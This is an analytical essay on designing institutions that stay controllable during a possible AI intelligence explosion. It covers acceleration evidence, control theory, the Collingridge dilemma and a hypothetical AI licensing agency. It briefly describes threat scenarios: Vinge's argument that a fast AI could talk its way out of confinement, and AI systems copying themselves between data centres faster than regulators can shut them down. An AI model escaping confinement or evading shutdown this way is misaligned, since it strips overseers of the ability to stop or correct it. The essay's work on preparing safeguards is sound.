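# Can Governance Be Made Singularity-Proof? Designing Institutions to Stay Controllable Under Rapid Technological Change

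## What does it mean to make a governance system proof against a singularity?

A governance system is the set of institutions, rules and technical tools that a society uses to make, enforce and change its collective decisions. It includes parliaments, courts, regulators, treaties, constitutions and the software that agencies use to do their work. A statute can take years to pass and a treaty longer, which is tolerable as long as the things they govern also change over years. Some researchers think technology could outpace these processes if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because it might then advance many times faster than it does today. It is an open question whether people can design institutions now that they will still be able to steer under those conditions.

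"Singularity-proof" is not a standard term. The relevant work goes by other names: preparedness for an intelligence explosion, adaptive regulation (rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in), lock-in (states of the world that are very likely to persist for a very long time), and loss of control over AI. "Proof" also needs a stated limit, just as a waterproof watch is rated to a depth such as fifty metres. For an institution, the rating would have to specify who keeps control of what, against which disturbances, for how long, and with what probability.

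### Three senses of "singularity"

The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a sufficiently good machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He was already concerned about control, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep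 it under control". Later writers mostly speak of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations across most intellectual tasks.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its popular name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, conflates three ideas that are worth separating.

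One idea is Good's, that progress feeds on itself and so speeds up. Many authors call this the "singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats the word as a common name for the intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the two terms interchangeably.

The singularity can also mean a limit to prediction. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded", and he reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future.

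The oldest sense of "singularity" is a break in history. Vinge took it from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human essential.

Acceleration and unpredictability can occur separately. Progress could accelerate tenfold and remain fairly easy to forecast, and a single invention could end an era without any acceleration. Designers of institutions can try to measure and plan for acceleration, but a true limit to prediction threatens the whole project because nobody can list the changes the design has to survive. "Intelligence explosion" now mostly refers to acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems and capabilities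 grow much faster than human researchers could achieve alone. "Singularity" refers to the point or period at which change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict beforehand what follows. Some economists define an intelligence explosion more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but that is a property of equations that no institution will literally face.

Vinge was pessimistic about governance. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also thought confinement was hopeless, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to think up advice that happened to set it free. He thought people could still "establish initial conditions" for the transition, though he doubted that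 anyone would know how best to influence it. Much of the present literature is about this limited possibility.

### Why speed is a problem for institutions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest recent argument about speed. The world's supply of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold each year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI workers of fixed ability 25-fold a year. This increase matters little while those workers can do little research, but once their combined output matches that of human researchers, it accounts for most of the growth in total research effort.

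How much extra effort would it take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade? The two authors use a standard model from growth economics, in which technology grows at the rate

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, allows for people duplicating each other's work, and β, set at 2.4, for ideas getting harder to find. With 4 per cent more researchers each year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold (10 to the power 1/0.75) and then grow by 40 per cent a year for ten years, which multiplies it by another 29 or so, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate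 its own improvement, AI research effort still rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity with humans. In the model, that produces more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

Much of this margin depends on the form of the equation, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote. If much research has to happen in sequence, so that extra researchers help only logarithmically, the same ten-million-fold increase gives growth of about 20 per cent a year. That is not far above the 15 per cent they count as a tenfold speed-up in that version, and it doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find. Drug trials, laboratory equipment and slow experiments would also hold progress back. They answer that average progress can be fast while some fields stand still, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that abundant AI thinking would make each remaining experiment far better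 designed. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about what AI researchers could do and has not yet been tested by measurement, so "a century in a decade" is a serious possibility rather than a reliable forecast.

To show what such a decade would be like, they compress everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

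If every process sped up equally, though, history would run faster and end in the same place. The difficulty is that people would still read, argue, sleep and change their minds at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have rigid timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. That notice period is sensible in ordinary times, but if events moved ten times faster, as much would happen in fifteen days as now happens in five months.

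Threats and defences may also speed up by different amounts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help to design both, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. In cyber security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at machine speed.

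MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help governments a great deal in keeping up with change. But they point out that some of the hard decisions will come before such advisers exist, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

### The evidence on acceleration in late 2026

The most familiar measure is the time horizon tracked by METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in early 2025, cited a doubling time of about seven months. More recent estimates are shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot, and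 Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a range of four to seven months.

It is less clear how much a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model that went from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gained a factor of ten. Some of the early doublings thus took little improvement in ability, but this was not true of the later ones, which concern people most.

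METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the tasks AI can manage are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

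Time horizons measure what models can do, but not whether AI is speeding up AI research. The most direct evidence on that question dates from November 2026. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed some 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence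 that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the finding. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain.

A doubling of speed is still not a self-sustaining explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

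- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort (about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year)
- the response of research effort to more capable AI (unknown)
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms (about 6.5, on an index of model ability from the research institute Epoch AI)

The unknown number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues don't believe the fourfold figure, but even if it were right, it would amount to only 9 per cent a point. They concluded in September that the loops were not yet strong enough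 to sustain themselves but appeared to be strengthening. Good was too quick to write "unquestionably", because a machine that designs better machines may still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input.

The METR study does not overturn that result, because Anthropic was not working with a fixed supply of chips, but it does make a strengthening loop easier to believe. Tadepalli, using a different model, finds two conditions for an explosion from software alone. AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, and each unit of computing power has to yield more research fast enough. The return for each condition must exceed 1, and a high return on one cannot make up for a low return on the other. His central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, which is only just above the threshold, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulated draws. He leaves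 out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training stops the process, so that figure is better read as a sign that the outcome is unknown than as a reliable probability.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Even a narrow acceleration would cause trouble for institutions. It would come first in software and mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and legal bodies might lag behind a rapid rise in capabilities.

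### What people propose

Chan and colleagues sort the preparations into three groups. The first is visibility. Companies would report standard figures on how much of their research AI does and how quickly that research advances, and outside auditors would check the figures. Without them, a government could miss the start of an intelligence explosion, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

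The next group of measures paces and constrains development. They include conditions that a developer must meet before continuing, limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, options to halt particular workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying an international agreement. Vinge's objection about competitors applies most strongly to these measures, which is why verification takes up so much of the discussion. A further worry is that a government could use such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

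The third group, adaptation, includes emergency plans, safe use of AI inside government, and safeguards on what officials may do with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add early work on questions that no institution yet handles, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.

All of these measures can be called "singularity-proofing" because of their timing. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare the measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

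## What would a design have to guarantee?

A measure that governments prepare now and activate years later needs a clear purpose, or nobody will be able to tell whether it worked. The usual purpose is that people should stay in control, which is so vague that almost any outcome could count as success. To become a claim that could turn out false, it needs a rating like the one on a waterproof watch. In symbols, such a guarantee form looks like this:

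for every d in D: P(W keeps control of X throughout T | d) ≥ p

The form has five parts: W is the person or group in control, X is what they control, D is the list of disturbances, T is the period and p is the probability. A disturbance is any outside change that institutions have to absorb or respond to, such as a new weapon or a sudden shift in economic power. The words "for every" make the claim easier to state because a designer has to know what happens if a disturbance comes, but not how likely it is. A promise about the overall chance of staying in control would also need those likelihoods, and nobody has them for an intelligence explosion.

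The probability that an institution will last depends on the period considered. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and the years are independent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If technology advanced ten times faster, a decade might bring many more disturbances, so a good record from ordinary times would be a poor guide.

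### Resilience of what, to what?

Ecologists had a similar problem with the word "resilience". Land and water managers kept asking how to measure it, but it had several meanings. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, defined it as the size of the disturbance a system can tolerate before a different set of processes takes over. They argued that measuring it requires specifying resilience "of what to what", meaning which state of the system and which disturbances.

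The main example is a lake that can be either clear or turbid. While the water holds little phosphorus, the bottom of the lake has plenty of oxygen, and iron in the sediment binds the phosphorus. If too much phosphorus washes in from farms, algae grow, sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen. The sediment then releases its phosphorus and feeds more algae. Each state sustains itself, and a threshold separates them. The resilience of the clear state is its distance from that threshold. This distance shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment, even while the water still looks fine, and eventually reaches zero.

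The choice of disturbance makes a large difference. In 1971, managers finished diverting sewage from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, but the water hardly improved because phosphorus from fertiliser, larger dairy herds and spreading suburbs had replaced the phosphorus from sewage.

It also matters what is supposed to survive, and over what period. In the rangelands of New South Wales, shrubs spread over the grass that sheep eat, and wool prices fell. Some graziers switched to goats, which eat many of the shrubs, so grazing proved more resilient than wool production. To show why the period matters, Carpenter and colleagues give the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food. Once too little forest was left, the soil could no longer recover between crops, so the axes had increased resilience in one period but reduced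 it in the next.

This covers three parts of the guarantee form. It gives no probability, and it doesn't specify who is in control, since a lake can stay clear whoever manages it.

### Seeing and steering

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, defines two things a controller needs, observability and controllability. A system's state is the set of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. A system is observable if you can infer its state from measurements. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that feedback control needs reliable real-time estimates of the state. A system is controllable if an input always exists to move it from any given state to any desired state in a specified time, according to *Models of communication and control for brain networks* (2020).

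Here is an invented example. Let n be the number of copies of an AI system that are running, and h the total harm they have done so far. A regulator adds or removes copies at the rate u, and each copy does harm at the rate k:

dn/dt = u

dh/dt = k · n

Engineers write such a system as dx/dt = Ax + Bu and check whether the columns B, AB and so on span every dimension of the state. Here B is (1, 0) and AB is (0, k), so the system is controllable even though the regulator acts on the harm only through the number of copies. Observability depends on what she measures. If she measures the harm, she can work out the number of copies from how fast the harm rises, but if she only counts copies, she will never learn how much harm there was before she began counting.

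The analogy with institutions can mislead, even in this small model. "Controllable" means that the regulator can reach any combination of n and h, including one with less total harm than there is now, which the equations allow only if the number of copies becomes negative. The standard test assumes that states and inputs can take any value, but real regulators cannot undo a death or hire a million inspectors overnight.

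Limits on the input matter even more if the copies multiply by themselves. Suppose they grow at a rate of 10 per cent a day and the regulator can shut down at most 500 a day. She can eliminate them if there are fewer than 5,000, but above that number they multiply faster than she can shut them down. The system passes the standard test in both cases. This threshold works like the one in the lake. With 2,000 copies running, she can still eliminate them all after a sudden addition of just under 3,000. If the growth rate doubles while the number of copies stays at 2,000, the threshold falls to 2,500 and her margin to 500.

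Other differences are harder to repair with better equations:

- Nobody has a reliable model of how a parliament or a ministry responds to inputs, and rapid technological change could make any such model obsolete.
- The controllers are part of the system. Companies lobby legislators, and people behave differently when they know what a regulator measures.
- An engineer starts with a desired state, whereas much of politics consists of arguing about which state is desirable. People also disagree about what control means.

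*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports the more radical view that political systems "defy managerial control" because they reproduce themselves and do not simply turn inputs into outputs.

Full controllability would be a terrible goal, because a society that somebody could move into any state at will would be a tyranny. A sensible guarantee would name only certain changes that the controllers must be able to make, and what they have to see to make them in time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which applies theories of control to AI companies, emphasises that information has to arrive early enough for an intervention to alter what happens.

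### Lasting and staying changeable

People who call for robust institutions often have two goals in mind. One is for the institution to persist, with the same rules and powers after a disturbance. The other is for its rightful controllers to remain able to change it. If a legislature abolishes an agency by an ordinary vote, the agency does not persist, but the legislature's control is intact. A dictatorship may persist even though its rightful controllers cannot change it. Carpenter and colleagues list dictatorships, along with polluted water supplies, among the undesirable things that can be highly resilient.

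The two goals call for different tools. Entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, helps the rule last but makes its mistakes harder to correct. Too much entrenchment leads to lock-in. But if everything can be changed, a temporary majority could permanently give away everyone's power. At a minimum, therefore, the rightful controllers' ability to make changes has to persist.

A region can also adapt without anyone steering it, as when the Australian graziers moved from sheep to goats because prices changed. Their leases allowed only grazing, so they needed further permission to grow crops or sell timber. Carpenter and colleagues judge that these restrictions made farms less resilient over a generation, so rigid rules can shorten the life of what they were meant to preserve.

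### The dilemma of control

To make changes in time, the controllers need to know which changes to make. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that they usually find out too late. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now the effects are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that they are hard to change. Collingridge calls such a technology entrenched, using the word more loosely than lawyers do.

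Better forecasting looks like the natural way out, but Collingridge rejected it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives one reason why forecasting is hard: early technologies are still changing shape, and many effects appear only once people have deployed them widely and built them into economic life. Collingridge therefore treated these choices as decisions under ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes. He advised them to choose in ways that make mistakes cheap. His criteria, as set out by Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, and by Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, are these:

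- A decision is easy to correct, or corrigible, if people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake would do only a little damage that they could repair quickly and cheaply.
- A system is easy to control if its controller can respond to an error in a short time and loses little performance meanwhile. The "control cost" is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.
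- Options stay open if people keep several technical alternatives available and don't depend on one. Many small power stations, for instance, leave more room for manoeuvre than a few very large ones.
- A choice is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake soon, and if the mistake makes "little difference to the final pay-off" compared with the right choice.

If nobody knows the control cost, options with low fixed costs are safer, since abandoning them loses less money. Collingridge also looked for warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases. "Easy to control" is a more useful idea for institutions than controllability in the engineering sense, because it includes how much a correction costs and how long it takes.

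Collingridge regarded correctability, controllability and open options as equivalent, and admitted that all of them are expensive. He also claimed that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its environment. This matters for an intelligence explosion because, if he is right, designers could build institutions that are easy to correct without first listing the disturbances they might face.

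Croy objects that decision-makers would not know how much flexibility to pay for. No organisation can spend its whole budget on finding and fixing errors, and the right amount depends on how frequent and serious the errors will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. In 1908, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was as impossible as foreseeing the pollution. Counting options does not make sense either, because every decision closes some and opens others, so people need some idea of which ones they will want. And if time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible path may be reasonable. Croy recommends a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible.

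He is right that a design has to specify the disturbances, but the forecast can be rougher than he suggests. If some mistakes would be irreversible and very large, even a modest chance of one can justify giving up a lot for the ability to stop. People can know that much without knowing what form the mistake will take.

Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's proposal. He wanted the people a technology affects to share in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence over stronger parties. In his later work he wanted rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto. That may prevent large mistakes, but it also slows every correction.

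### Desiderata for superintelligent AI

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, come closest to a specification for governance during a transition to superintelligence. They assume that such a transition may happen this century and ask what good policy would then look like. They look for changes of direction that people with many different values would all have reason to make, rather than trying to describe an ideal policy, which those people would disagree about.

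They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point. Each point represents someone's present view, and the arrow shows which way that view should shift under the special circumstances of the transition. If someone now gives economic equality the weight X, then in circumstances Y she should give it the weight f_Y(X), where f_Y might simply add a fixed amount. The approach works only if the arrows form a pattern, because if every ideology needed its own adjustment, f_Y would be just a "lookup table".

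Foreign aid shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose a state became so rich that 0.1 per cent of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Voters would then have reason to support the payment whether they cared about foreigners a lot or only slightly. Whether the state gave 1 or 10 per cent would matter less than whether it gave anything at all.

Bostrom and colleagues arrive at twelve desiderata under four headings.

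| Heading | What is special about the transition | What should count for more than it does now |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Vast technical gains, danger from AI itself, possible failures of global coordination, turbulence | Timely progress; AI that behaves as intended; the ability to stabilise the world if the alternative is catastrophe; order during rapid change |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, wealth and power may change hands, nobody knows who will win, wealth may be enormous | A share for everyone; a small fraction of resources for causes that few people oppose; continuity |
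| Population | Digital minds that may matter morally and can multiply fast | Preventing their mistreatment; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Unfamiliar questions, fast events, old norms that may no longer fit | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

The process desiderata bear most directly on control. Speed may require the ability to change constitutions quickly and to set up global arrangements much faster than states now negotiate and ratify treaties. Alternatively, governments could slow AI development until their ordinary procedures can cope. Adaptability means people can revise laws and norms to fit the new situation, so it supports keeping them changeable more than making them last.

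The list is incomplete as a guarantee. It covers disturbances most fully, because the special circumstances are in effect a list of them. It gives little detail about who is in control, requiring only that the transition be in the hands of "some agency", which may be one person or many, centralised or distributed. The paper's discussion of voting shows how much this matters. If digital minds received equal votes and could copy themselves, human voters could become a small minority even if the rule of one person, one vote stayed the same. The list also sets no fixed period, and the only probability it gives is "high probability", for the eventual arrival of safe superintelligence.

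The arrows also don't specify how far to move in each direction, so they don't settle conflicts between the desiderata. For example, a government that can rewrite its constitution in a week has gained speed but put continuity at risk. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to further research and say they will depend on who is to carry them out.

### A licensing agency and its promise

Suppose a country sets up an agency to license AI systems, under the slogan "No dangerous AI without public permission". With all five parts filled in, the promise might read as follows:

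> For ten years, a licensing board that the legislature appoints and can dismiss will be able to suspend any AI system running in this country's data centres that took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. If any event on the agency's list occurs, there will be at least a 95 per cent chance that every copy stops within 24 hours of the board's order.

The list contains a tenfold rise in licence applications within a year, a company that hides a system from inspectors, a data-centre operator that refuses an order, and a system that copies itself from one domestic data centre to another. The longer version includes much that the slogan left out. The promise does not cover foreign data centres, smaller systems, war, or a legislature that wants the dangerous system to run, and each part of it involves a trade-off.

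**Who keeps control.** The legislature relies on the board, the board on its inspectors, and the inspectors on the companies. *Who Can Say No?* describes such chains with principal–agent theory, which deals with people who act for others who know less and want something slightly different. To shorten the chain, the agency has to pay for inspectors who can examine the machines directly instead of depending on company reports. The legislature might dismiss a board for refusing a licence to a favoured company, but if nobody could dismiss the board, it would no longer be under the legislature's control. In either case, people abroad share the risk but have no say.

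To stop a system, the agency has to know where every copy is running and be able to shut it off reliably. Data-centre operators must therefore keep detailed records and install shutdown controls, which a hostile government or a hacker could also use. If the agency avoids this expense, it may end up with a register of licences but no way to stop any system. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) warns of this pattern, in which formal governance grows while operational authority weakens.

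A design has to specify which disturbances it guards against, and each one on the list requires spare capacity. If the agency normally handles 40 applications a year and each takes one person a year to review, it needs 40 reviewers, but a tenfold rise in applications would require 400. It would be cheaper to forbid anyone to run a system until the board has approved it. A surge in applications would then cause delays instead of letting unreviewed systems run, but the delays would harm developers and everyone who would have benefited from their products.

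The self-copying system is harder to shut down. With the earlier figures of 10 per cent daily growth and 500 shutdowns a day, the agency could clear about 475 copies within 24 hours. It would need 16 days to clear an outbreak that began with 4,000 copies, and it could never clear one that began with more than 5,000. The agency must either limit this part of its promise to outbreaks of fewer than 475 copies or pay for much faster shutdowns.

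**For how long.** Ten years is a long time to keep a threshold fixed. In the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improve roughly threefold each year. If that means a given ability needs a third as much computation every year, then after ten years it needs about 1/59,000 of the original amount. By then, systems as capable as the first ones to require a licence would fall far below the threshold. The board could be allowed to lower it, but then a few appointed officials would decide how many more people and machines come under their authority. If the legislature kept that decision, the threshold could change only as quickly as the legislature could act.

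**With what probability.** *Who Can Say No?* asks for observable evidence that somebody has used a power, including an actual stop, because a governance structure can exist without anyone being in control. The agency could provide this evidence by running unannounced drills in which it orders real systems to shut down. To show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that its orders work at least 95 per cent of the time, it would need 59 successful drills in a row. Showing that they work at least 99 per cent of the time would take 299. Each event on the list would need its own series, and every drill would interrupt somebody's business. The results would also apply to a real event only as far as the drills resembled it, and a company that knows an order is a drill has little reason to refuse.

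## Can institutions correct mistakes fast enough?

The licensing board in the example could stop an AI system within 24 hours because somebody had set up the order and the off switch beforehand. Most real corrections take much longer. Somebody has to notice the problem, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and then people have to carry out the decision. The correction delay is the total time these steps take, from the start of the problem to when the decision takes effect, and the problem can keep growing throughout.

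### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the general difficulty the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The pacing problem makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a technology has even longer to become entrenched before anybody tries to control it.

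Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the best-known exponent of the idea. He argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies are slowed by procedure and courts take years. As a result, some technologies operate under outdated rules and others with hardly any oversight. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he recommends soft law for AI, meaning standards and codes of conduct that no court enforces. He admits that soft law is far from perfect but suggests that the alternatives may be worse.

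Institutions are slow partly by design. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that US agencies must follow so many procedures to make a rule, and face such legal risk afterwards, that they increasingly avoid making rules. Instead, they issue guidance documents and take informal enforcement action, which is quicker but less transparent and makes it harder for voters to hold anyone accountable.

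### Is law really losing a race?

Other legal scholars think the image of a race is misleading. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that people who complain that law fails to keep up rarely explain what keeping up would mean. Most inventions need no new law. Killing somebody is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and drivers of the latest car have to obey the existing traffic rules.

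Courts also adapt the law constantly, since a judge can't refuse a case just because it involves new technology. In 1955 an English court had to decide when and where a contract accepted by telex was formed. Judges had one rule for acceptance by telephone and another for acceptance by post. A telex was instantaneous like a phone call but written like a letter, and the court chose the telephone rule. Bennett Moses acknowledges that this way of making law is slow and piecemeal, but she thinks it is sometimes better than legislation.

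Sometimes the law is even early. English landowners traditionally owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", but a court limited that rule in 1815, reasoning that a balloonist would otherwise trespass on every field he crossed. In vitro fertilisation also led to an early dispute. According to *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), the first case about harm to an embryo concerned events in 1973, about five years before the first birth, but the court did not decide it until 1978, around the time of that birth.

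Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, adds that the race metaphor assumes the progress of law and technology can be measured, and that nobody has justified this assumption. She prefers to ask what kind of legal problem an invention has caused. It may create a need for a special law, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make a rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for a rule. The kind of problem affects how quickly institutions can respond, because a judge can clarify an uncertain rule in the next case, but only a legislature can set up a licensing agency.

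Dickinson goes further. He believes that general law on fraud, injury, contracts and crime can already handle most new technologies, and that however fast technology moves, the law "must not chase it". One of his examples is California's privacy act of 2018. Legislators feared that voters would approve a privacy ballot initiative funded by a property developer, so they rushed through their own act, taking some of its wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. Its definitions were vague, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. The example suggests that a quick decision can be a worse one, although Dickinson concedes that the act did expand users' rights.

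Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, set out twelve arguments that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of the idea. The criticisms are strongest against attempts to say how many years "the law" is behind. They do not remove the correction delay, which is specific to a particular problem and does not depend on a race between law and technology. General law also works mostly after somebody has suffered harm, found out who caused it and sued. This is fine for harms that money can repair, but works much less well for a system that copies itself or a weapon that kills the people who would have sued. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) puts considerable trust in the law's ability to update itself, but still expects the pacing problem to return with AI systems that differ markedly from today's.

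### What a delay costs

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows during a delay of L months by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier (the most advanced) AI models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 1 January 2028, which gives a real value for L of about 18 months from signing. At a doubling time of four months, that is 4.5 doublings, or a factor of about 23. At seven months, the factor is about 6.

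The doubling is in the length of task that AI systems can complete in METR's tests, not in the danger they pose. A system that can handle tasks 23 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might have gained the one ability that makes a catastrophe possible. The calculation therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the first audited systems may differ from the ones legislators had in mind.

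Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers can use the 18 months to build compliance programmes and combine them with those for the California and New York laws. Even after the waiting period, the audits are annual, so a developer's lapse just after one audit could go unnoticed for most of a year. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a quicker channel, through which large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, by default every three months.

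### When correction stops working

The growth factor measures how large a problem becomes before anyone corrects it. A toy model helps explain a separate question, whether repeated corrections can then bring the problem under control. The model is only illustrative and is not based on data from real institutions.

Let x be a deviation from what the controllers want, such as the number of AI systems running without a required safeguard, compared with the number they are prepared to tolerate. Left alone, the deviation grows at the rate a. A regulator pushes back with strength k, but she responds to the size it had τ months ago:

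x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

Any k greater than a would work if there were no delay. With a delay, she can fail in two ways. If k is too small, the deviation outgrows the correction. If k is too large, she keeps pushing after the deviation has gone, because her figures are out of date, and x falls below zero. She then reverses, again too late, and each swing is larger than the last. In politics, this might look like a sweeping ban, a hasty repeal and then an even harsher ban.

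To find the values of k that avoid both failures, try a solution of the form x = e^(st). This gives

s = a − k · e^(−sτ)

The deviation dies away if every s that solves this equation has a negative real part. One boundary is at s = 0, where k = a. The other is a steady oscillation, s = iω. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

a = k · cos(ωτ) and ω = k · sin(ωτ)

and dividing the second by the first gives

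tan(ωτ) / (ωτ) = 1 / (aτ)

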